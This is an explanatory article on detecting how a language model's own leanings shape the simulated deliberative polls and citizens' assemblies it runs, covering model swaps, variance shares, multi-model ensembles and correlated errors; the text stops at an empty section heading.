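# How to detect a language model's own values in the deliberations it simulates

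## What simulated deliberation is and how the model can shape its outcome

A simulated deliberation is a discussion in which a large language model plays all the participants. Researchers write the characters, have the model answer a policy question as each one, let the characters argue, and then ask the question again. The procedure comes from the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. Deliberative polls are one type of mini-public, in which a small group of citizens, usually chosen at random, studies an issue and reaches a view.

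Real mini-publics are slow and expensive, while a simulated one takes minutes. If a model can play citizens who think a question through, the result might also be a guide to what people would want after reflection, and some proposals would have developers use it to decide how their AI systems should behave. But a single model writes every line, so any leanings it picked up in training can enter the characters, the arguments and the final vote. The value imprint is the part of a simulated outcome that comes from the model's own leanings rather than from the people it represents.

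### How a run works

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports separate simulations on six models of South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll, which considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6.

The committee behind the real poll had released the records of its opening survey, and Jang and colleagues drew 498 of them so that the mix of sex, age and initial opinion matched the real panel. They turned each record into a persona, a single line giving age, sex, province, occupation and party. The prompt tells the model that it is a South Korean citizen with that profile. An agent is the model given a persona and the discussion so far. Each time an agent speaks or votes, the researchers send the model a new prompt with the persona at the top. Only the persona and the discussion so far carry over between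 turns.

Then they poll each agent privately, presenting two positions, resume or halt, and requiring it to pick the closer one. The positions have no letters or numbers and appear in random order, because labels and order can affect models' choices. They never add the answers to the conversation.

The agents then read a briefing, which Jang and colleagues wrote as two summaries of almost identical length, 339 and 342 Korean characters. The case for resuming includes the 1.6 trillion won already spent, and the case for halting includes the 3.8 million people who live within 30 km of the site. Half the agents read the case for resuming first. All the agents then answer the survey again, and both summaries stay in every later prompt.

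The agents then deliberate in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent speaks once, in random order. Before each turn, the model receives the full transcript so far and a request for two to four sentences. After each round, the agents take the private survey again, now with the transcript above it. The outcome is the share of agents choosing "resume" among those who choose a side.

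Not every design includes group discussion. The diagnostic in *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) polls the agents, gives them a balanced briefing, polls them again, and compares the shift in their answers with the shift among people who read the same briefing.

The model's leanings can enter the deliberation in several ways, one of which is through the personas. You can't tell much about what a person thinks of nuclear power from five attributes, so the model has to fill in the rest, and it seems to do so in much the same way each time. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave the original multiple-choice questions from a Korean environmental survey to personas that had a written life story as well as demographic details. Even so, with GPT-6-sol as the simulating model, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time,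 compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents matched on those traits.

The discussion can also let the model's values shape the outcome, because a single model writes the argument, the reply, and the answer that records whether the argument worked. In earlier experiments, Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drift towards the model's own stance whatever persona they are given.

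Jang and colleagues name two conditions that a simulation must meet before it can stand in for a public. Its agents must reproduce how opinions are distributed across the groups in the population, and they must respond to one another, so that the exchange affects their final opinions. Because agents can seem to have a lively discussion without influencing one another, the researchers use a control run called a sealed monologue, in which each agent sees only its own earlier turns. If agents change their answers just as much in the control as in the discussion, their peers did not cause the change, and the model itself may have.

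### Extrapolated volition and Leike's proposal

Before there were language models, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a future powerful AI should aim for what people would want after reflection. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and points at box A when the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is B. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would predict what everyone would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish to be and had grown up longer together, and it would act where those predictions converge. Fred's case is easy because he is only missing a fact, but nobody has a procedure for working out the answer to a question like abortion. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not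 Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the scheme needs a solution to "the whole extrapolation problem" before it can give any guidance.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested a way to start anyway. Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, begins from the observation that technology companies mostly decide for themselves what their chatbots may say. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody can convene one for each of the millions of small value questions that come up in training a model. His proposal has four steps:

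1. Collect value questions, for instance chatbot requests that fall in the grey areas of a content policy.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with the help of AI assistants, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate the recorded participants, given their background texts.
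4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine the results.

He imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that would let the user contest it. Pressing the button would start a debate in a simulated mini-public about whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read it in full or join in.

Step 4 leaves many choices open. The agents might talk until they reach a compromise, cast ranked votes, or use quadratic voting, which lets a minority use more of its influence on the questions it cares about most. Leike concedes that a bad method of combining views could ruin the exercise. He also lists as drawbacks the stereotypes absorbed from pretraining text and the technical difficulty of simulating people who change their minds.

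Leike calls the scheme a concrete step towards extrapolated volition, but it stops well short of that because the model is meant to represent people as they are now. When people change their moral views, someone has to record new deliberations, so moral progress in the system can be no faster than it is among humans. Leike wants to keep checking simulated verdicts against real mini-publics, which he considers the measure closest to what matters but also the most expensive. He also proposes rerunning a deliberation with different participants to see how much the verdict changes. The same model simulates the participants in every run, so this check would miss a leaning that the model gives to every persona.

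Recording real people is still the strongest feature of the design. In a discussion of Trott's *Alignment: Do What I Would Have Wanted You to Do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that if a language model with no further training is told to do what someone would have wanted after careful thought, it will produce the text most likely to follow such a prompt on the internet. That differs from the result of careful thought. Leike's third step replaces internet text with transcripts of actual deliberation. This answers only part of the objection, because the transcripts show what ordinary participants concluded in the time they had.

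### Votes that become training data

When a model's own values shape a deliberation it simulates, the result misleads people who read it. If developers train another AI system on that result, the system takes on those values too. There is already a small example of training on simulated deliberation. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have fairly consistent preferences, some of them objectionable, and tried to overwrite them with those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

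They built 12,746 questions, each asking which of two states of the world is preferable. For every question they drew six citizen profiles from US census data (age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state) and assigned each a party at random, Democrat or Republican. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, then voted as each of the six. The citizens never discussed anything, so this is a simulated vote more than a simulated deliberation. The target for each question was the share of the six votes that went to the first option:

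p = (votes for option 1) / 6

Mazeika and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose the first option with probability p. On questions held out from training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and they report that its political bias visibly shrank.

The same simulated citizens supply both the training target and the score. If Llama-3.3-70B tilts their votes, the smaller model learns the tilt, and learning it well raises the score. The prompt suggests that the designers had some tilt in mind, because it tells the simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and the simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This looks like a manual correction for a model whose simulated citizens come out too far left. Agreement with the assembly can't show whether the correction was too small or too large, because no real citizens voted on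 the questions.

### A notation for the errors

It helps to split a simulated outcome into parts. The notation below is a bookkeeping device with no source in the literature, and it simplifies a good deal. Take the outcome to be a percentage, such as the share of agents who end up in favour of a policy. Then

outcome for model m = h + c + d_m + e

where h is the result sought, c is the error that all the models under comparison share, d_m is the further error peculiar to model m, and e is the variation between one run and the next. To keep c and d_m apart, let c be the average error across the models, so that the d_m terms average out to zero.

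Suppose that 60% of a real panel would end in favour, so h = 60. Two models share a ten-point tilt against the policy, so c = −10. Model A is four points above the pair's average and model B is four below. Ignoring e, A gives 60 − 10 + 4 = 54 and B gives 60 − 10 − 4 = 46. The opposite outcomes show that at least one model is wrong, but the two results alone can't reveal that their average, 50, is ten points too low.

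The four kinds of test see different terms:

- A model swap, which reruns the simulation with everything fixed except the simulating model, shows d_A − d_B plus some run-to-run noise, because h and c cancel in the subtraction.
- An ensemble, which combines several models, shrinks the d_m terms and e by averaging and leaves h + c.
- Measuring and altering the model's own leanings shows how strongly they push the outcome, and so gives a clue to the size of c + d_m, without fixing h.
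- A human baseline, the recorded opinions or behaviour of a real group, supplies a value for h and so exposes c + d_m as a lump.

The value imprint is only part of c + d_m. Mazeika and colleagues assigned every citizen to one of two parties, so their assembly would have had no independents whichever model they used. That error belongs in c, but it doesn't reflect any model's values. The same would be true of errors caused by a slanted briefing.

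Simple addition also fails when percentages are close to 0 or 100. When Jang and colleagues asked whether family policy should put flexible working ahead of higher parental-leave pay, 100% of personas chose flexible working in three of their six models, against 61% of survey respondents. Those three models could differ a lot in how strongly they lean towards flexible working, because a percentage cannot go above 100. The error terms can also change with the question, the persona and what other agents have just said, and a single number per model would miss that variation.

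### Three meanings of h

The symbol h conceals the hardest part, which is deciding what the simulation is supposed to get right.

It could be what a particular real group would conclude, given the same briefing and amount of time to talk. This is the most modest meaning and the only one researchers can observe directly, by convening the group.

The target of a simulation could be what the whole population would conclude if everybody deliberated. Nobody can observe that, but a deliberative poll with a random sample estimates it. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of roughly four points, and more if the people who agree to attend differ from those who decline. A simulation that misses one real panel's result by three points may therefore be no further from the population's conclusion than the panel is.

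h could also be what an idealised group would conclude with far more knowledge and time than any real one, which is the meaning that extrapolated volition needs. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave a deliberately rough example: emulate a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, have them live together in comfort without dying, and let them debate what an AI should do with the universe until a large supermajority backs a plan. The commenter expected that slightly different versions of this set-up could produce quite different results, and would have accepted one chosen at random. Others in the discussion doubted that extrapolation has a definite result, since the order in which people meet arguments affects which ones they come to trust. If they are right, h in this third sense is a range of answers, and a gap between two models might reflect that range instead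 of an error in either.

The same result can count as an error or a success, depending on whether the simulation is meant to match a real group or an idealised one. Suppose the agents abandon a popular position after reading an accurate fact that most real participants would dismiss. That is a failure by the first standard but may be what the designers wanted by the second. Leike ran into a version of this problem, since he would like simulated participants to be smarter than people without changing their values, and he notes that education tends to change people's values. So anyone whose simulation misses its human baseline can reply that the agents thought harder than the humans, and nobody can check that reply because nobody has held the idealised deliberation.

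## Running the same deliberation on a different model

The simplest way to look for a model's own values in a simulated deliberation is to run the simulation again on another model and compare the results. This method needs no human data, so researchers can use it on questions that no real group has discussed.

### How to carry out a swap

Everything except the simulating model has to stay the same, including the personas, briefing, prompt wording, group make-up, speaking order, number of rounds and rule for reading answers.

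When the model changes, other parts of the set-up tend to change too. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to play users of home and car assistants. With all three, personas who put comfort first were more satisfied than personas who wanted their devices to run for less time, but results on a task about a breakfast stop differed between models. Some of the assistants' technical connections and part of the prompt assembly also varied between set-ups, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the models.

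Each model then needs several runs, because the same simulation on the same model gives a different result each time. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Results vary even at temperature zero, which should make the model pick the likeliest word every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of twelve AI agent set-ups ten times and found that scores at temperature zero varied enough that an apparent improvement measured on a single run could be chance. Conversations between agents can also vary with the agents' names and identifiers. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), every run began by giving the agents new ones, which was enough to send runs in different directions at temperature zero.

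The repeats are more useful if every model gets the same random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), so that run 7 on model A and run 7 on model B have the same groups and speaking order. It also helps to count a whole run as one observation. The 498 agents in Jang and colleagues' nuclear simulation talked to one another in groups, so they aren't 498 independent pieces of evidence about the model.

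Too few runs on the second model can leave small effects unclear. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) had groups of agents decide whether to operate on a patient immediately, and varied the persona of the chair. On ten cases, an autocratic chair raised the share of decisions to operate by 37 percentage points compared with a neutral chair, an avoidant chair lowered it by 57, and a consultative chair made no difference. When the chair and deputy were moved to another model, GPT-5.6-terra, the effects became +30, −50 and −10. The two large effects clearly persisted. The −10 is harder to interpret, because the swapped version had only one run per condition, and one different decision in ten cases shifts the result by 10 points.

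### What the subtraction leaves

The notation from the previous section makes it possible to see exactly what a swap measures. The outcome of run r on model A is

y_A,r = h + c + d_A + e_A,r

with h, c and d_A as before and e_A,r as the chance variation of that run. Averaging over R runs leaves the first three terms alone and shrinks the last:

ȳ_A = h + c + d_A + ē_A

Model B has the same h and, by definition, the same c. Subtracting its average gives

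ȳ_A − ȳ_B = (d_A − d_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

Both h and c cancel out. The two models in the earlier example ended at 54% and 46% in favour when the right answer was 60%. If both had leaned 20 points further against the policy, they would have ended at 34% and 26%, and swapping one for the other would still have shown a gap of eight points.

The remaining question is whether eight points is more than chance. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of s_A on one model and s_B on the other, the standard error of the difference is

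√(s_A²/R + s_B²/R)

Suppose, for illustration, that both standard deviations are five points. With one run per model, the standard error of the gap is about 7.1 points, so a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. With ten runs per model, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the same gap is more than three and a half standard errors.

### The share of variation that follows the model

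A swap between two models gives one difference. With more models, researchers can ask how important the choice of model is compared with the other choices they made. They run every model with several samples of personas and several wordings of the instructions, repeat each combination, and estimate how much variance each factor contributes:

model share = V_model / (V_model + V_persona + V_wording + V_run)

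Suppose, for example, that the final percentage in favour has a standard deviation of 6 points between models, 3 between persona samples, 4 between wordings and 2 between repeats. Squaring these gives variances of 36, 9, 16 and 4, so the model's share of the total variance is 36/65, or 55%. If the persona samples were far more varied, with a standard deviation of 12 points, their variance would rise to 144 and the model's share would drop to 36/200, or 18%, although changing the model would move the result by exactly as much as before. The share is therefore hard to interpret without the effect in points.

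This is probably why published shares differ so much. *Stable Personas* (2026) measured how strongly simulated people express their assigned persona. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the agents' self-descriptions, the model for 0.3%, the prompt for 0.5%, and variation between conversations for 6.8%. But different personas were supposed to produce different scores on that measure, so the result mostly confirms that the models followed instructions. It provides little evidence about questions the persona leaves open, such as a person's view of nuclear power.

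Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, found a much larger role for the model. They built a small social network in which agents write posts and comment on one another's, with personas taken from Moltbook, a real platform whose users are AI agents. Two, three or four different models ran the agents in each network, from a pool of five open-weight models of similar size, each from a different developer. The researchers rotated the personas among the models, so a persona might run on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in one run and on Mistral's Magistral-Small in the next. Across 214 runs, this let them separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the model playing it.

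The table shows how much of the variance in the number of comments an agent received per post was explained by the language model and how much by the persona. The held-out figures come from predicting data that the statistical model had not been fitted to. They give the fairer comparison because there were 43 personas and at most five language models, and a factor with many categories fits chance patterns more easily.

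| Models in the network | Model | Persona | Model, held-out | Persona, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

A negative figure means the prediction was worse than guessing the average. So model and persona are equally predictive with two models in the network, and the model becomes the better predictor as more models are added. Some of the model's growing advantage may come from which models were present. All 24 of the four-model runs included both gpt-oss-20b, which attracted the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs it was in, and Magistral-Small, which agents on every model tended to avoid. Most two-model runs had only one of them or neither. The mix of models matters a good deal elsewhere too. When Roytburg and Ippolito left out every two-model run containing GLM-4, the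 model's share fell to 2.3% and the persona's rose to 13.3%.

The mechanism is more interesting for simulated deliberation than the exact percentages. A simple classifier looking only at word and character patterns could tell which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time, and it did almost as well on personas it had never encountered. Once the researchers accounted for the style and length of an agent's posts, knowing the model added almost nothing to the prediction of its comments. So the model's influence passed through the text, and it persisted whichever character was supposed to be writing. (The personas weren't empty. A classifier could pick the right one out of 43 about a third of the time, against 2.3% by chance.)

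Agents on different models shared a network and reacted to one another, so this comparison doesn't swap the model for a whole simulation. It also measures attention, not opinion, and a deliberation in which one model's arguments attracted more replies might still end with the same vote.

### Varying the wording along with the model

The variance formula above treats the effects of model and wording as separate quantities that add up. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Its agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player trying to maximise its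 long-term payoff, but the researchers wrote the description as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran 30 games for each condition on each of four models, pairing the games by seed.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph layout and 23.0% with the list. The largest difference in cooperation between any two layouts was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. The layouts that had similar effects also differed by model. GPT-5.2 cooperated only 1.2 points less with the table than with the paragraph, while for Gemini the table had a similar effect to the list.

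Changing the paragraph to a list lowers GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points and DeepSeek's by 1.3, so the measured effect of swapping one model for the other changes by almost 74 points. A team that used only the paragraph and a team that used only the list would reach very different conclusions about how much the choice of model matters. d_m therefore depends on the wording as well as the model.

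Testing the wording on a single agent first won't reliably catch this. Against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting, the change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points on average. Against another copy of itself, the shift was 75.2 points, because each player's choices affected the other's next move. DeepSeek's average shift shrank from 10.1 points against the fixed strategies to 1.3 against a copy of itself. Swapping the model therefore requires rerunning the whole deliberation.

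Some results held on every model. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. Raising the chance that an agent was active in each round made agents interact more with like-minded ones on all four models. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding before any runs what must still hold for a claim to be accepted. This could be the existence of an effect, its direction, or its size within some tolerance. For a simulated deliberation, "a majority ends in favour" is much easier to defend across models than "62% end in favour".

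In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of model, wording and population size on a broader set of tasks. They simulated 30 classic social-science experiments with known human results, such as whether a change in the rules raised cooperation. They ran all 30 on eight models with five different samples of simulated participants. The score is the share of runs in which the simulated effect went in the same direction as in the human study, minus the share in which it went in the opposite direction. A score of 1 means every run matched the human direction, and 0 means the two shares were equal.

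Scores across the eight models ranged from 0.140 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 0.453 for GLM-5.3. Zheng and colleagues then tested GLM-5.3 with five paraphrases of the instruction that tells the model to play a role. The worst paraphrase scored 0.220 and the best 0.593. That spread of 0.373 is wider than the 0.313 spread across the eight models, so a model swap that used a different wording could easily rank the models differently.

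Doubling the number of agents raised the score by only 0.067, a difference well within chance, and choosing different participants made no detectable difference either. So running a bigger simulation can't replace testing more models and more wordings. But the evidence on size is limited, because it comes from GLM-5.3 alone and the confidence interval for doubling runs from −0.120 to +0.267, which includes effects as large as some of the differences between models.

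The experiment the agents were in was the largest factor in whether a simulated effect went the right way. Its partial η², a measure of explained variance, was 0.353, compared with 0.015 for the model running the simulation. The model's effect was real but small on average. The results of a model swap on one policy question are therefore a poor guide to the next, and a model may lean strongly on nuclear power but not at all on parental leave.

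A reasonable design is to write perhaps five paraphrases of the instructions before seeing any results, run every model on every paraphrase, and report both the average gap between models and how much that gap varies across paraphrases. With four models and ten repeats of each combination, this takes 200 runs per question, which is a lot but still far cheaper than convening a mini-public.

### New versions count as different models

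Developers replace their models every few months, usually under a similar name, and the new version may simulate people less accurately than an earlier one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested how well 47 text-generating models reproduced the answers of real Lithuanian employees to a 68-item survey about their work. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored below an earlier release by more than chance would explain, and no line's newest release scored clearly better. Providers also sometimes change the model behind a name without announcing it.

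Even the way a model is accessed can affect the results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary text generator and through a service that returns a probability for each answer option. They scored how well each reproduced the pattern of correlations between survey items, with 1 as a perfect match. The text generator scored 0.566 and the probability service scored 0.339. However, the prompts also differed, and the researchers couldn't check whether the two services ran the same underlying model.

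Updating the simulating model swaps it for a different one, even if unintentionally. A project that simulates deliberations over several years needs to record the exact version and service behind each result, and rerun some of the old questions whenever either changes. Otherwise, a shift in the simulated public's opinion may be due only to a software update.

### Choosing models that aren't close relatives

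Swapping in a nearly identical model would reveal nothing, and a reader could mistake that for evidence that the model's own values had no effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher for pairs from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. When both were wrong, two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, so a swap between two of the best models may reveal less.

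Models from different companies may not be independent, because developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs (distillation). *TokenPrint* (2026) found that distillation moved a student model built on Llama towards its teacher, even though the two shared no weights. A developer's documentation may not mention that a model was distilled.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to check from outputs alone. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a file compressor to compare them. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

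NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

When two texts share patterns, the compressor can use the patterns in one to shorten the other, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then repeated the calculation on scrambled versions of the same texts to remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters each model uses and how often.

They tested the measure on ten sets of questions with known answers. The rate at which two models made the same mistake, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 for the closest fifth or so of model pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not help, because the rate was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar meanings and 0.139 for the least similar. The measure is a modest guide, since even the most distant pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance. It also concerns factual errors,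 and models could differ on facts while leaning the same way on values.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers as correct or incorrect. Switching models hardly changed the accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but the share of mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer changed by up to 56.1 percentage points. The models made so few mistakes that this change could come from a dozen or so answers. Still, two models with the same score on a capability test may lean in different directions, so similar scores are no reason to leave a model out of a swap.

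### What a difference proves and what agreement leaves open

If the gap between two models is larger than chance would produce, at least one model must be shaping the outcome. The personas, briefing, rules and wording were the same for both, so none of them can explain the gap alone.

If the simulation has a single right answer and two models give results eight points apart, at least one model is wrong by four points or more, but the swap doesn't show which. Model A may be right and B eight points too low, B may be right and A eight points too high, or both may be far too low. A third model that agrees with A doesn't prove that B is the faulty one. The five models in *Before You Poll with LLMs* each failed to match a real deliberative poll in a different way, so swapping one for another would have revealed plenty of disagreement but no model to trust.

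A gap between models may also come from something other than their values. A model may misread the briefing or give answers that the software can't parse. Ye and colleagues counted an answer as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry. That rule is reasonable, but it would make a model with untidy formatting look selfish. Researchers should at least check how often each model refuses or gives an unreadable answer before they call a gap a value imprint.

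Finding no difference is much weaker evidence, and the first check is whether the swap included enough runs to detect one. If results vary by five points between runs, as in the invented example, it takes about 22 runs per model to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the gap to plus or minus three points. A team that did three runs per model and reported "no significant difference" would have missed gaps of several points.

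Two models can also produce the same overall result while differing by subgroup. Suppose 80% of simulated Democrats and 20% of simulated Republicans end in favour of a policy on model A, while both groups split evenly on model B. If the groups are the same size, overall support is 50% on both models. Comparing the results by subgroup, and how far opinions moved as well as where they ended, would reveal the difference. These comparisons would not help where every persona on both models gives the same answer, as on Jang and colleagues' flexible-working question.

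And two models may agree because they absorbed the same leaning from similar training text, which no number of repeat runs would reveal.

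## Combining models from several developers

If no single model is a safe choice, a team might use several. It can either run the whole deliberation separately on each model and average the final results, or put agents running on different models in one discussion. Averaging is easier to analyse because the models never influence one another. In a mixed discussion they do, so the result can depend on which model speaks first and which one changes its position.

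### Averaging separate runs

Suppose a team runs the deliberation R times on each of M models and averages everything. In the notation introduced earlier, the average is

ȳ = h + c + (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_M)/M + ē

Here c means the average error of all the models the team might have picked, and the M models it did pick are a random draw from them. Every model's outcome contains h and c, so averaging leaves them unchanged, while positive and negative d terms partly offset each other. Earlier, c meant the average error of exactly these M models. Under that definition the d terms cancel completely, so it can't be used to estimate the benefit of adding a model.

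Let σ_d be the standard deviation of d across that larger pool, and σ_e the standard deviation between runs. The expected squared error of the average is then

c² + σ_d²/M + σ_e²/(MR)

Only the second and third terms shrink as M grows. Suppose c is −10 points, σ_d is 6, σ_e is 5, and each model gets ten runs. The typical error (the square root of the expression) falls from 11.8 points with one model to 10.2 with nine. If c were −2, it would fall from 6.5 points to 2.9. The spread between models is the same in both cases, so a team can't use it to tell how much an ensemble will help.

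Forecasting gives a real example of c, because events eventually show which forecasts were wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated it on average, by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points. Averaging the three would leave an overestimate of about 11 points, more than Claude's alone.

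### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

The effective number of models is the number of models with unrelated errors that would give as precise an average as a given set of correlated ones. Suppose each of k models has an error that varies from question to question with variance σ², and that the errors of two models have an average correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. Here there are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², so the average of the k errors has variance

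[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

An average of n independent models would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to calculate how much information a sample loses when its members resemble one another. With r = 0 the effective number is k, and with r = 1 it is 1 however many models there are. For r between 0 and 1, the effective number approaches 1/r as k grows but never exceeds it.

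| Models in the ensemble | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The right-hand column shows Spiro's case, in which the errors of the three forecasting models had an average correlation of 0.77. Together, the three were about as informative as 1.2 models with independent errors. Spiro says the correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

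The formula misses any error that is the same on every question, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around each model's own average. The 0.77 therefore excludes the constant part of the three models' lean towards "yes". When models share a constant lean, the effective number makes the ensemble look better than it is.

Asking one model the same question many times adds very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B choose the better of two answers and took a majority vote over repeated samples. One sample was right 46.3% of the time, and a vote of five 48.2%. For the Qwen3 models tested, errors on repeated samples had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

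### Nine models worth about two

Developers often have a panel of models grade other models' work by majority vote, on the theory that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the fullest test of this theory. It used nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

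Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and the most common human label counted as the right answer. Kohli drew the pairs in equal numbers from those on which people mostly agreed, those on which they agreed somewhat and those on which they were badly split. For each model he recorded a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between the error records of all 36 pairs of models. The average was 0.391, so

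9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and five models to 1.96. If further models were as alike as these, adding more would never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.391, or roughly 2.6.

To measure how much this lowers accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel in which each model kept its own error rates on easy, medium and hard pairs but made its mistakes independently of the others. That panel's majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, 22 points lower, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On two other sets of sentences, the effective number was 2.35 and 2.48, and the real panel fell short of the simulated one by 14.0 and 7.6 points.

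The obvious remedies did little. Reworded prompts, reversed answer options and a higher temperature all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94, which is a discouraging hint for simulated deliberation, where agents produce a lot of reasoning before they vote. More elaborate ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli set the weights with the help of the right answers. (One further method did better on one dataset and worse on another.)

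Choosing one model per company didn't help either. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

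Kohli estimates that human panels do about twice as well, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8. He drew ten labels per pair from the pooled human answers, treating the annotators as interchangeable. The comparison favors people because the annotators also supplied the answer key, so any misreading that most of them shared became the right answer. When the answer key comes from another source, people can look as alike as models. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a paper from a company that sells predictions of website tests, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 experts which of two versions of a web page had won a real trial with customers. The experts agreed with one another a good deal but did no better than chance, and the panel was equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts.

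Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models and still got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They found more room for improvement in choosing which models to include. Starting from the five or seven most accurate models, they replaced at most two, and in all eight cases found a panel that was slightly more accurate and had 25 to 56% more diversity on their own measure. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on accuracy and took the place of models from the top six, which largely duplicated one another. But finding those swaps required human labels for every item, which a team doesn't have when it simulates deliberation on a question that nobody has deliberated on.

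### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that unrelated models also share wrong answers. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

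Some of the most similar pairs of models had no known connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and architectures. A team that takes the best model from each leading company is therefore choosing among the models that most resemble one another, and this problem may get worse as models improve.

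### How far this carries over to questions of value

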